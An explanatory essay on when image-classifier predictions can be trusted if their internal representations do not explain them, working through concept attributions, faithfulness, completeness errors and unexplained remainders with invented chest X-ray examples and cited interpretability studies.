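# Trusting image-classifier decisions that the internal representation does not explain

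## What would it mean for a representation to explain a prediction, and for the prediction to be trustworthy?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "husky" or "wolf", or "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples instead of following rules that someone wrote down. A training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers, often many millions of them, until its outputs mostly match the labels. The network can be very accurate without its developers knowing why it gave a certain picture a certain label. Interpretability research tries to find out why. How far that research has to succeed before anyone should act on a label is a separate question, and the answer depends largely on what "explain" and "trustworthy" mean.

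### From picture to label

A picture enters the network as a grid of numbers. Each layer computes new numbers, called activations, from those of the layer before it. The activations at any chosen layer between the picture and the label are the classifier's internal representation of the picture, and all the computation after that layer is the prediction head. The head produces one raw score per class, called a logit, and the class with the highest logit becomes the label. The margin is the difference between the highest and second-highest logits. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, write the whole computation as f(x) = g(h(x)), where h turns the picture x into its representation and g is the prediction head.

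The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. With two classes and a logit margin of 2.5, the winning class gets a probability of 1/(1 + e^−2.5), or about 92%. A classifier's "confidence" usually means this top figure, the maximum softmax probability. It is computed from the logits alone, so if a misleading feature of the picture produced the logits, it also produced the 92%.

### What counts as an explanation

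The representation always explains the prediction trivially, because applying g to h(x) produces the scores. But h(x) may be thousands of unnamed numbers, which a doctor can't use. People want an explanation in terms of concepts, which are properties of a picture that a person can recognise. Kůr and colleagues define a concept as a function that gives each picture a value from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). Their example is the presence of wheels, which may help explain the label "vehicle". A concept extractor estimates that value from the representation.

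A representation usefully explains a prediction when a person can read concepts from it and those concepts account for the score that the classifier's head produced. The second condition is easy to overlook. For example, "taken at night" may be perfectly readable from a classifier's activations even though the head gives it no weight.

Suppose a chest X-ray classifier labels an image "pneumonia" with a margin of 2.5. An interpretability method attributes 1.6 of this to a cloudy patch in the lower lung and 0.6 to a blurred edge of the diaphragm. The other 0.3 is the unexplained remainder, which no named concept accounts for. In general, such a method adds a baseline and one contribution per concept, then compares the sum with the model's actual score. A related concern is completeness, which is how well the model's outputs can be recovered from the concepts alone. Researchers measure it in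 several ways.

### Faithful and plausible

An explanation can be false even if its numbers add up. Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) is about language models, but its terms also apply to image classifiers. It distinguishes plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects what the model did. An explanation can have either one without the other. Suppose the X-ray classifier relies on a tag that one hospital prints in the corner of its pictures, because that hospital supplied most of the pneumonia cases in the training data. The tag is a spurious signal, meaning that it goes with the label in the data but has no real connection to the disease. A heat map that highlights the cloudy lung could convince a radiologist, but it would be unfaithful. It would be more useful to have a map that highlights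 the tag, even though it would look absurd, because it would show what the classifier relied on.

*A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) points out that researchers can assess plausibility by asking users, but user studies do not settle faithfulness. It warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may deceive users about how a model behaves, and *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* suggests that this combination may be the worst case. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives the example of a clinician who wants to know whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence. Given a plausible but unfaithful explanation, the clinician would rely on the wrong grounds.

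A check on faithfulness must therefore involve the model, and an explanation must be able to fail it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes this a condition of explanation in general and cites a 2018 result that if a method produces the same picture after someone randomises the network's weights, we learn nothing about the network from the picture. Passing such a check is also a matter of degree.

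Reasonable tests of an explanation can disagree. Shanklin and colleagues discuss two, both developed for text. Sufficiency measures whether the prediction survives when one keeps only the evidence named in the explanation, and comprehensiveness measures whether it collapses when one deletes that evidence. Suppose a classifier would give an X-ray 92% for pneumonia from either a cloudy patch or a hospital tag alone, and 95% from the two together. An explanation that names only the patch does well on sufficiency, because keeping the patch alone lowers the prediction only to 92%. It does badly on comprehensiveness, because deleting the patch also lowers the prediction only to 92%. Shanklin and colleagues prove that two such criteria can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders, and they conclude that evaluators have to justify their choice of test by how people will use the explanation.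 In this example, deletion is the more informative test for a doctor worried about hospital tags.

### Three things "trustworthy" can mean

Trust is a person's attitude, while trustworthiness is a property of the thing trusted. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) add that a model is trustworthy only with respect to some "contract", a specific behaviour that the user counts on, and that anyone discussing trust should say which contract they mean. People discussing image classifiers switch between at least three contracts without saying so.

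A prediction can be trustworthy in three senses. The first is *correctness of the label*, meaning that the label on this picture is probably right. Estimating whether a single label is wrong is called failure prediction. The second is *reliability on similar pictures*, meaning that the classifier gets a high share of pictures like this one right. The third and most demanding is *soundness of the reasons*, meaning that the classifier is right because of properties that will still go with the label in another hospital or country. Sound reasons matter because of distribution shift, the difference between the pictures on which developers trained and tested a model and those it classifies in use.

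A classifier can label some pictures correctly and reliably for bad reasons. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a deliberately bad classifier trained on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's appearance. It is therefore correct and reliable on wolves in snow, but it also labels a husky in snow a wolf. Its reliability on "pictures like this one" depends on which pictures count as similar. It is never wrong on wolves in snow, but if the comparison group also includes dogs in snow, the error rate depends on the proportion of dogs. Choosing the right comparison group requires some idea of what the classifier responds to.

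Conversely, a model with poor overall accuracy can still give trustworthy labels on some inputs. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues imagine a two-class model that is right half the time, no better than a coin toss. From an explanation, a user learns that the model is right more often on some kinds of input than on others. The user can then tell which labels to take seriously, even though the model's performance hasn't changed.

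Formal definitions of trustworthiness tend to combine correctness with justification. *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability* (Kästner, Langer and colleagues, 2021) defines a system as trustworthy to a person in a context if it works properly there and the person would be justified in believing so. *Automated Trustworthiness Testing for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Cho, Cousins-Baxter and colleagues, 2024) takes this to mean being right for the right reasons, so any wrong label is untrustworthy by definition. It uses plausibility as a proxy for right reasons, with a tool for text classifiers that checks whether the words in an explanation are related in meaning to the class name. The tool performed poorly when compared with explanations that people had labelled by hand. A better tool of this kind would still measure plausibility, and would catch bad reasons only where the explanations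 are faithful to the classifier.

### The LIME definition

The photographs of wolves come from the paper that introduced LIME, one of the best-known methods of feature attribution, which scores how much each part of an input contributed to a prediction. LIME divides a picture into contiguous patches of similar pixels, greys out random selections of patches, and records the classifier's output each time. It then fits a weighted sum to the results, counting the versions closest to the original most heavily. The weights in that sum are the explanation of the prediction. LIME uses only the classifier's inputs and outputs, not its internal representation.

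To test whether such explanations help, Ribeiro and colleagues had to define an untrustworthy prediction. They took classifiers of book and DVD reviews and randomly labeled a quarter of the word features untrustworthy, as a stand-in for things a sensible user would discount, such as leaked data. A prediction counted as untrustworthy if removing these features from the review changed it, and trustworthy otherwise. Simulated users who relied on LIME's explanations matched these labels better than users of three simpler methods.

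This definition concerns whether the reasons for a single prediction are sound, without reference to the true label. In the X-ray example, the margin is 2.5, and we can assume for simplicity that contributions add up. If the hospital tag contributed 3.0 to the margin, removing it leaves −0.5, so the label flips and the prediction is untrustworthy even if the patient does have pneumonia. If the tag contributed only 1.0, removing it leaves 1.5, so the label stays the same and the prediction counts as trustworthy, although a spurious signal contributed to it.

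The definition has a gap when the representation does not explain the prediction, because someone has to list the unreliable features before they can be removed. If most of a margin comes from something nobody has identified, it will not be on the list, so removing the listed features will change nothing and the prediction will pass by default.

### Explained or not, correct or not

Suppose the X-ray classifier labels four patients "pneumonia", each with a margin of 2.5 and therefore 92% confidence. The patients and numbers are invented.

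| Patient | Margin from readable concepts | Unexplained remainder | Actual condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.2 | 0.3 | pneumonia |
| B | 2.2 | 0.3 | fluid from heart failure |
| C | 0.4 | 2.1 | pneumonia |
| D | 0.4 | 2.1 | healthy |

Patient A is the ideal case, in which the classifier detects a cloudy patch and a blurred diaphragm and assigns the correct label. Patient B has the same cloudy patch for a different reason, and the classifier assigns the wrong label. The explanation for that label is faithful, and a radiologist would find it plausible, but the concepts the classifier used are not enough to determine the diagnosis.

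For patient C, the label is right but nearly all of the margin is unexplained. The margin could come from a fine texture that really does accompany infection but that radiologists have no word for. The prediction would then be trustworthy in every sense above, though unexplained. The margin could equally come from the hospital tag, in which case the label is correct by luck. Relying on the tag would give the wrong label for patient D, whose image has the tag but who does not have the disease.

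The doctor does not see the last column, so she cannot tell A from B or C from D. Knowing how much of a margin the concepts account for can help her only if labels with a large unexplained remainder are wrong more often than labels with a small one, which has to be measured. A small remainder also does not prove that a prediction rests on good reasons. If the interpretability method included "hospital tag" among its concepts, a prediction based entirely on the tag would count as fully explained.

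### Unexplained so far, or beyond explaining

The 2.1 that no concept accounts for in patient C might reflect a poor method or something deeper. Ribeiro and colleagues give a clear example of the first. LIME's usual explanations point to patches of a picture, so they can't explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", which depends on the tone of the whole image. "It is sepia" is an easy reason to understand, but the method had no way to express it.

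Scale is a harder obstacle. Ribeiro and colleagues note that if hundreds or thousands of features contribute significantly to a prediction, nobody can be expected to understand why the model made it, even if they can inspect every weight. Some things may also be impossible to explain to a given person. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) models explanation as a search through networks of knowledge and finds that it can fail even with complete knowledge, perfect communication and aligned incentives. This is a theoretical result about explainers and listeners in general, and it does not establish that any particular classifier contains something that cannot be explained. In practice, when an investigator using today's methods finds no readable concept, they cannot tell whether an explanation is impossible or their search, with its particular vocabulary, missed it.

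It also matters who the explanation is for. Kästner and colleagues remark that a new cancer-detection system might be trustworthy to an engineer who understands it in detail but not to an oncologist who has no insight into how it works.

### The claim and its opposite

The claim to test is that nobody should trust a decision that the representation does not explain. In *A Trustworthiness Score to Evaluate DNN Predictions*, Ghobrial, Hond and colleagues (2023) make a version of this claim for computer vision. They argue that a system has to demonstrate that it is trustworthy, so it needs interpretable explanations. Their system counts a detection of a person as trustworthy only when it also finds features such as a face, a palm or legs in the right place.

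The argument is strongest when the doctor is using the classifier, because she does not know the right label. She has the classifier's confidence figure, which comes from the same computation that is in doubt, and its test record. The record applies to her patient only if this X-ray resembles the tested ones in the features the classifier responds to. If she cannot explain the prediction, she does not know what those features are. Acting on the label then means assuming, without knowing, that her patient is patient C and not patient D.

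Baron (2025), by contrast, argues in *Trust, Explainability and AI* that the kinds of trust that require explanation are not appropriate for AI. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, summarises the position as holding that a sound inductive basis is enough. People trust a doctor who can justify a diagnosis, but they also trust one with a long history of correct diagnoses, and Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues treat both as legitimate sources of trust in a model. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, replies that for many current systems explainability is better even when judged by outcomes, because human oversight and accountability suffer without it.

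This argument, too, is strongest with a concrete example. Patient B shows that a good explanation does not make a label right. The doctor cares about whether the label is right, which a test record measures directly, and a hospital can compile one for the unexplained predictions alone. Suppose it collects a thousand past X-rays on which readable concepts accounted for little of the margin, and checks the diagnoses. If the label was right 980 times, the error rate already reflects any effect of the missing explanation, and the doctor has no further reason to hold it against the next prediction.

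That works if the tested pictures match the ones still to come, a condition that Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues spell out. A defender of the first claim can accept the condition and the arithmetic. The remaining dispute is whether anyone can know that the condition holds for the next patient without knowing what the classifier responded to in the pictures of the last thousand.

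## How can one measure how much of a prediction is explained?

To get figures like those for patients A to D from a real classifier, an investigator needs a rule for dividing a score into parts and some idea of how far to trust the division. The division is easiest at the end of the network, where the arithmetic is simple.

### Dividing up a class's weights

In many classifiers the last layer is linear. Each class has its own list of weights, called its weight vector. To compute a class's score, or logit, the layer multiplies each number in the representation by the corresponding weight, sums the products and adds a constant. *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) uses this linearity to divide a logit among concepts. Each concept is also represented as a vector, learned from pictures on which people have marked the concept. A least-squares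 fit then finds the mixture of concept vectors closest to the class's weight vector, and the part that the mixture misses is the residual. The set of concepts differs between classes, since a pillow helps to explain "living room" but not "airport".

The weight vector can be written as w = s₁q₁ + … + sₙqₙ + r, where the q's are concept vectors, the s's are the fitted amounts and r is the residual. Taking the dot product of both sides with a picture's representation z splits the logit, excluding its constant term, into matching parts. Each concept i contributes sᵢ(qᵢ·z), and the unexplained remainder is r·z.

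Suppose the representation has only two numbers, the pneumonia class has the weight vector (3, 4), and the only concept, "cloudy patch", has the vector (1, 0). The best fit to the weight vector is three times the concept vector, which leaves a residual of (0, 4). A picture with representation (2, 0.1) gets a logit of 6.4, of which the concept supplies 6.0. A picture with representation (0.5, 1.5) gets a logit of 7.5, of which the concept supplies 1.5. With the same class and the same fit, the concept accounts for 94% of the first logit and 20% of the second. "Cloudy patches explain the pneumonia class" may therefore be a fair summary of the weights but a badly wrong explanation of the prediction for an individual patient.

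The sum is always exact because the remainder is one of its terms. Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022) get the same exactness at earlier layers in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*. They split the representation into perpendicular parts and put them back together, which leaves the classifier's output unchanged. They divide one "basketball" logit into four parts, which they interpret as detecting the court, the outfits, the faces and the ball. The contributions would add up to the logit just as well if nobody could interpret any of the parts, so an exact sum is no evidence of understanding. The measure that matters is how much of the sum comes from parts that nobody can interpret.

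### Rebuilding the representation from concepts

The method of Zhou and colleagues requires the investigator to choose the concepts in advance. Other methods search the activations for recurring patterns, which people name afterwards. The framework of Kůr and colleagues covers many of these methods. An encoder E turns a picture's representation h(x) into a short list of concept values, and a decoder D approximately rebuilds the representation from that list. The investigator then feeds the rebuilt representation to the classifier's head g. This gives a second classifier, f_A(x) = g(D(E(h(x)))), which uses only the information kept in the concept values.

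Kůr and colleagues define three errors. Each is a root mean square, meaning the square root of the average squared size of the discrepancy across all pictures.

- The reconstruction error compares the representation h(x) with its rebuilt version D(E(h(x))).
- The fidelity error compares the classifier's scores f(x) with the scores f_A(x) that its head gives the rebuilt version.
- The model completeness error compares f(x) with the best scores that any head at all, including one built for the purpose, could compute from the concept values.

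The fidelity error concerns the classifier's own head. The completeness error asks only whether the concept values contain enough information to recover the scores.

The three errors form a chain:

completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error

The right-hand inequality depends on L, a limit on how fast the head's output can change. If two representations are a distance d apart, the head's scores for them differ by at most L × d. So on every picture, the scores for the original and rebuilt representations differ by at most L times the distance between those representations. The inequality still holds after we square both sides, average over pictures and take square roots, so the fidelity error is at most L times the reconstruction error.

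The left-hand inequality holds without such a limit. The completeness error is the lowest error that any head can reach, and one possible head is the decoder followed by the classifier's own head. Its error is the fidelity error, so the completeness error cannot be larger. It also follows that if the decoder rebuilds the representation perfectly, all three errors are zero.

For a single logit from a linear head, L is the length of the weight vector, which for (3, 4) is 5. If the rebuilt representation is off by (0.3, 0.4), a distance of 0.5, the logit is off by 0.9 + 1.6 = 2.5, the most the bound allows. If it is off by (0.4, −0.3), also a distance of 0.5, the logit is off by 1.2 − 1.2 = 0. Reconstruction errors of the same size can therefore change the logit by the maximum amount or not at all, depending on their direction relative to the weight vector.

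Kůr and colleagues measured real errors in a ResNet-50 (a standard image network) trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They tried five ways of finding concepts, with 5, 25 or 50 concepts each. Just before the final layer, the fidelity error was about a quarter of the bound, and one step earlier it was about a tenth. Reconstruction errors lay mostly in directions that had little effect on the head's output. Replacement heads trained on the concept values reduced the error by at most about 9%. This suggests that the information was mostly missing from the concepts rather than badly decoded, although a better head might exist.

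Running the head on the rebuilt representation gives the discrepancy for a single image directly, without the bound. The bound is useful because it explains why methods that only try to rebuild the representation also tend to preserve the classifier's scores.

The chain does not measure whether a person can understand the concepts. If the "concepts" are just the raw activations, all three errors are zero. Kůr and colleagues accept this limit and leave the meaning of the concepts to a separate evaluation.

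### Completeness as a share of accuracy

Scoring a set of concepts for completeness predates this framework. In *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2020) learn a map from the concept values back to the representation, feed the result to the classifier's original head, and measure how often the resulting label is correct. They rescale that accuracy so that random guessing scores 0 and the original classifier scores 1. If the classifier is right 90% of the time, random guessing among ten classes is right 10% of the time, and labels predicted from the concepts are right 74% of the time, the completeness score is (74 − 10)/(90 − 10) = 0.8.

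For a single yes-or-no concept and a classifier with two labels, *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) proves that the score's main term reduces to how well one could guess the classifier's label from the concept alone. Suppose half of all X-rays show a cloudy patch, and the classifier labels 90% of those "pneumonia" and 30% of the rest. Someone who guesses "pneumonia" whenever there is a patch, and "no pneumonia" otherwise, matches the classifier on 90% of the X-rays with a patch and 70% of those without, or 80% overall.

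Yeh and colleagues also divide the completeness score among the concepts, using a method called ConceptSHAP to calculate how much each one adds to the total. They do this for all classes together or for one class at a time, but either way the result describes a collection of pictures. The completeness score is a poor guide to a single prediction for two other reasons. First, it counts labels, so a prediction that the concepts barely support counts the same as one they support strongly. Second, it compares those labels with the truth, not with the classifier's output. If the classifier and its concept-based version each got 900 of 1,000 pictures right but failed on different pictures, the completeness score would be a perfect 1, although the two would disagree on 200 labels. Kůr and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing the concept-based scores with the classifier's own scores.

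### Contributions that add up

A fidelity error covers all the concepts together. Measuring how much one concept, such as a cloudy patch, contributed to a score requires dividing the score among the concepts, which can be done in more than one way. Attribution completeness is the requirement that a baseline plus all the contributions equal the classifier's actual score.

Return to the X-ray with a margin of 2.5. Suppose the decoder and head together compute the margin as 2.0 × cloudiness + 1.2 × blur, and that this X-ray has a cloudiness of 0.8 and a blur of 0.5. Kůr and colleagues consider three rules for the contribution of cloudiness:

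- Insertion starts from no concepts and adds cloudiness. The margin rises from 0 to 1.6.
- Occlusion starts from both concepts and removes cloudiness. The margin falls from 2.2 to 0.6, again a difference of 1.6.
- Gradient-times-input multiplies the concept's value by the margin's sensitivity to it, 0.8 × 2.0 = 1.6.

The rules agree because the formula is affine, meaning a constant plus a fixed multiple of each concept value. Adding a concept therefore has the same effect regardless of which others are present, and the sensitivity is the same everywhere. Blur contributes 0.6 under every rule, the total is 2.2, and the remainder is 0.3. The decoded head (the decoder followed by the head) is affine if both parts are. This is common when the investigator works just before the last layer and explains logits. The decoded head is generally not affine when the investigator explains probabilities,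 because softmax is not affine.

When concepts interact, the rules can disagree about how much each concept contributes. Suppose the margin is 2 × cloudiness × blur, so that neither concept has any effect without the other. If both equal 1, the margin is 2. Insertion gives each concept a contribution of 0, because adding one alone does nothing, and the remainder is 2. Occlusion gives each concept 2, because removing either brings the margin to zero, so the contributions total 4 and the remainder is −2. Gradient-times-input also gives a total of 4 and a remainder of −2. The two concepts determine the margin completely, so these remainders come from how the rules assign contributions.

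Kůr and colleagues therefore show that the attribution error is at most the fidelity error plus an "additivity error", the gap between the sum of the contributions and the rebuilt classifier's score. In their ResNet-50 tests, the four methods with affine decoders had additivity errors below 0.00002. With a nonlinear decoder and 50 concepts, the additivity error was more than 4 for occlusion but less than 0.1 for gradient-times-input. Their theoretical limit for that decoder was in the thousands, which is too loose to be useful.

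For the affine methods, the contributions added up almost exactly to the rebuilt classifier's score for the predicted class, but that score typically missed the real classifier's by about 6 logit units (the fidelity error). A bar chart of these contributions would look perfectly consistent, and a reader could not tell that it described a different model unless it also showed the remainder. Fifty concepts are few for 1,000 classes, so a larger set might reduce the error considerably.

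### Comparing the remainder with the margin

The label depends on how the predicted class's logit compares with the others, so the unexplained remainder's share of that logit alone is not enough to judge whether the remainder is too large. Suppose a classifier has to choose between A, "pneumonia", and B, "heart failure", and an investigator has divided both logits into an explained part and a remainder.

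| | Total | From concepts | Unexplained remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of A | 6.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Logit of B | 5.0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Margin, A minus B | 1.0 | −2.5 | +3.5 |

The classifier's label is A, but the concepts alone would give B by a margin of 2.5. The remainder shifts the margin by 3.5 towards A, which reverses the result. A doctor who saw only the row for A would see that readable concepts supply a third of the logit, and might call the prediction partly explained, even though those concepts together favour diagnosis B.

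A large remainder can also be harmless. Suppose concepts contribute 3.0 of class A's logit of 6.0 and 1.0 of class B's logit of 4.0, leaving a remainder of 3.0 in each. Half of A's logit is unexplained, but the remainders cancel when B's logit is subtracted from A's, so the concepts account for the whole margin of 2.0.

A more basic problem with measuring what percentage of a logit the concepts account for is that the logit's zero point is arbitrary. Adding 10 to every class's logit changes that percentage but not the label or any of the probabilities, because softmax depends only on differences between logits. The margin is itself a difference between logits, so it stays the same.

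If the remainder in the margin is smaller than the margin, the concepts alone still give the classifier's label a higher score than the rival. For patients C and D, the remainder was 2.1 of the 2.5 margin. Without it the margin is 0.4, so the label would still be "pneumonia", at a confidence of about 60% instead of 92%. Those predictions are mostly unexplained, but their label does not depend on the unexplained part. With more than two classes, one has to repeat the comparison for every rival, because the concepts alone might give the highest score to a class that came third.

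In *Contrastive Concept Importance*, Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026) apply this kind of comparison to real classifiers. They extract ten concepts for a class, rebuild the representation from them, and divide the margin between that class and a chosen rival among the concepts. When they compared beagles with English foxhounds, two breeds that their ResNet-50 often confuses, one of the beagle concepts counted strongly in favour of "foxhound". Another mattered much more to the beagle logit than to the margin. Several important concepts seemed to capture general hound-like or dog-like evidence, which raises both logits and so partly cancels in the margin. More of the concepts separated beagles from Rhodesian ridgebacks, which the network confuses with beagles less often.

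Visser and colleagues checked their method's rankings by deleting concepts. Across 202 pairs of classes, deleting the highest-ranked concepts moved the margin in the expected direction by more than deleting random ones did. But they warn that ten concepts rebuild the representation imperfectly, so the order and signs of the contributions are more reliable than their exact sizes. This is a problem for the test above, because a signed ranking can show that a concept favours the foxhound but not whether the remainder is larger than the margin.

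### Some reported figures

The unexplained part of a prediction can be small. In *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025) explain why a network trained on scenes (the Places365 dataset) correctly labels a photograph "baseball field". The logit is 19.7, and their concepts leave a residual of 0.28, or 1.4% of it. The batter's box and the baseball stadium are among the concepts that raise the logit most, and the absence of a train also raises it.

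By the usual standard, this prediction is almost fully explained. Whether the unexplained 0.28 is small enough still depends on the logits of the other classes. If the runner-up class had a logit of 15, the unexplained 0.28 would not matter. If the runner-up had a fully explained logit of 19.5, the concepts alone would give it the label, because they account for only 19.42 (19.7 − 0.28) of the predicted class's logit.

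The low residual also depends on a correction term that makes up for imperfect learning of the concepts. Doumanoglou and colleagues fold this term into each concept's contribution, which reverses the sign for some concepts, including sky, wall and airplane. Many of those contributions were close to zero before the correction. Even so, a total can be accurate to 1.4% while some of the contributions are too unreliable to show whether a concept counted for or against the label.

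Studies that use sparse autoencoders usually report a different figure, explained variance. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rebuild a representation from a few active features out of a large learned set. Explained variance is one minus the ratio of the squared reconstruction error to the total variance of the activations. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) trained one with 8,192 features on a classifier that recognises 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy. The explained variance on test pictures was 0.9978.

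"Explained" has only its statistical meaning here. The 0.9978 is for all 8,192 features together, whether or not anyone can say what they respond to. Sharma selected the 100 most strongly activating features for inspection and chose eight with recognisable themes, such as landing gear or cockpits, for experiments. Switching off one of these features across the whole picture lowered the margin by 0.113 on average and never changed the label. Blurring the area where the feature was most active, along with its surroundings, lowered the margin by 4.9 and changed the label 22% of the time. The features point to regions that matter, but each one accounts for very little of the information the classifier uses from those regions. Sharma interprets this to mean that the evidence is spread over many features and places. Switching off groups of features might show a larger effect, but he did not test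 that.

Explained variance can be misleading even as a measure of reconstruction. Suppose a representation contains two numbers, brightness with a variance of 1,000 and the hospital tag with a variance of 1. An autoencoder that reproduces the brightness perfectly and drops the tag explains 99.9% of the variance (1,000/1,001). If the classifier's head ignores brightness and relies on the tag, the autoencoder has lost everything that determined the prediction.

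Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found a similar effect in language models, where a few unusually large activations put most of the variance along a single direction. In Qwen-2.5-7B, their autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33.0% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. The arithmetic is the same as in the example. The autoencoders rebuilt the dominant direction almost perfectly, so nearly all the error lay outside it. If a share w of the variance lies along the dominant direction, the total score understates the error elsewhere by a factor of about 1/(1 − w), which was about 890 here.

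This result comes from language models and may not hold for image classifiers, although Delisle and Tan mention earlier work that found unusually large activations in vision transformers, a common type of image network. Sharma's classifier is of another type, but he did not equalise the variances before training, so his score also gives most weight to the directions in which the activations vary most. An investigator can guard against this by reporting the error without the dominant direction, or by running the classifier's head on the rebuilt representation and measuring the change in the margin. The second check also accounts for which directions the head uses.

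### What a low error leaves open

A low average error can hide a large error on one picture. If the margin computed from concepts is exactly right on 99 X-rays and off by 5 on the hundredth, the root mean square error is √(25/100) = 0.5. That is small compared with a typical margin of 2.5, but the error on the hundredth X-ray is twice the typical margin. The average also applies only to the pictures used to compute it, and a different hospital's X-rays may contain patterns for which the encoder has no concept. For a doctor, the useful figure is the remainder on her own patient's X-ray, which a program can compute along with the label.

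Different sets of concepts can also produce low errors. Delisle and Tan trained autoencoders on the language model GPT-2 several times from different random starting points. On average, 47 of the 50 features with the largest effect on the model had no counterpart in another run. They attribute this to the dominant direction, which an autoencoder can rebuild equally well from many combinations of features. When they removed that direction before training, most of the top features recurred. Without this step, two investigators could report the same explained variance but list different features as the most important.

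The concept names are the weakest part of the explanation, because relabelling every concept at random would leave the reconstruction error, fidelity error and remainder unchanged. Doumanoglou and colleagues name their concepts automatically, by measuring how well the regions where a concept is active overlap with regions that people have labelled. They caution that a name may mislead where the overlap is poor, and several of their concepts share a name. Sharma named his features by eye and calls the names approximate. One feature that he associates with rear landing gear also responds to engines, and its 50 strongest examples all come from Boeing 737s. The right name for it might be "landing gear" or "Boeing 737", but "Boeing 737" would explain much less about why the classifier chose the label "Boeing 737".

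In the X-ray case, a wrong name could do harm. Suppose a concept named "cloudy patch" also responds to the hospital tag. The tag's contribution then moves from the unexplained remainder to the explained part, where it is labeled as a medical finding. The doctor is now worse informed, even though the remainder has shrunk and every measure of completeness has improved.

One can test whether a concept has been named correctly by changing the concept and observing how the classifier responds. Doumanoglou and colleagues trained a small network to recognise chess pieces after printing the word "rook" in the corner of half the rook pictures. When they added the word to every test picture, the network labelled all of them rooks, and its accuracy fell from 93% to 34%. Their method found a concept that coincided closely with the word. Suppressing that concept inside the network raised accuracy on the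 marked pictures to 65%, whereas suppressing a random direction made no difference in nine trials out of ten. This is good evidence that they had named the concept correctly, but they already knew which name to test because they had printed the word themselves.

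## Why does part of a prediction stay unexplained?

The unexplained remainder is calculated by subtraction, so its size does not show what caused it. For Patient C's X-ray, the remainder was 2.1 out of a margin of 2.5. The list of concepts might have lacked the one that mattered, or the network might have stored ordinary evidence in a form that the method could not separate. The classifier might have used a pattern that people cannot see, or the X-ray might have been unlike the training images. The explanation method might also have failed. These causes need different tests and have very different implications for the label.

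### A concept missing from the list

Explaining a classifier with a fixed list of concepts can reveal only what is on the list. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) mentions a skin-cancer classifier that scored well on its test data but based its decisions on whether the photograph contained a ruler. Dermatologists had put rulers beside the marks they already suspected. A list of medical concepts, such as "irregular border", would leave the ruler's contribution unexplained, even though a ruler is easy to recognise.

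The concept missing from the list can also be good evidence. *GLIMPSE* (2025), which is about models that answer questions about pictures, describes a model that answered correctly based on the surface and lines of a sports court, while people had looked at the players. If a list of concepts covered only the players, much of that answer would stay unexplained even though it was sound.

To test for a missing concept, an investigator can look at the pictures with the largest remainders, guess what they have in common, and add that concept to the list. If the guess is right, the remainder should shrink on new pictures. The test needs new pictures because adding any vector, even a random one, never worsens a least-squares fit on the old ones. Editing the picture is a stronger test. If painting out the hospital tag lowers patient C's margin by about 2.1 and doesn't change the contributions of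 the listed concepts, the tag was the missing concept. The classifier's reliability then depends on whether the tag will go with pneumonia in the next hospital, which a doctor can answer.

### Many features in the same units

A concept can be on the list and in the network and still be hard to isolate. A network may spread one property over many units, and a single unit may respond to several unrelated properties. A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature a direction and letting the directions overlap. Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate the features. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) work out when this succeeds.

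Cui and colleagues model a picture as a list of true feature values x, most of them zero. The network mixes these into a shorter list, the representation z = Wx. The autoencoder multiplies z by a matrix, sets any negative results to zero, and tries to rebuild z from what remains. Nobody can observe x, so training can only reward the autoencoder for rebuilding z. They prove that if the overlapping features point in opposite directions, or are evenly spaced like the corners of a polygon, then the transpose of W is an optimal matrix for the autoencoder. It then recovers WᵀWx with the negative values set to zero. In effect, this subtracts from each feature the features that overlap with it.

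In one of their examples, two numbers represent three features. Only the first feature affects the first number. The second number is raised by a cloudy patch and lowered by a pacemaker (the names are invented). If the features' true values are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the representation is (0.5, 0.2), because the patch and the pacemaker nearly cancel. The autoencoder recovers values of 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the patch, which is the strongest feature in the picture, looks weak and the pacemaker appears to be absent.

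The rebuilt representation in this example is exactly (0.5, 0.2), so the reconstruction error is zero and does not reveal the problem. The classifier's head has the same limitation as the autoencoder, because it receives 0.2 whether the X-ray shows a strong patch with a pacemaker or a faint patch without one. The network lost part of the information when it mixed the features, and no analysis of this layer alone can recover it.

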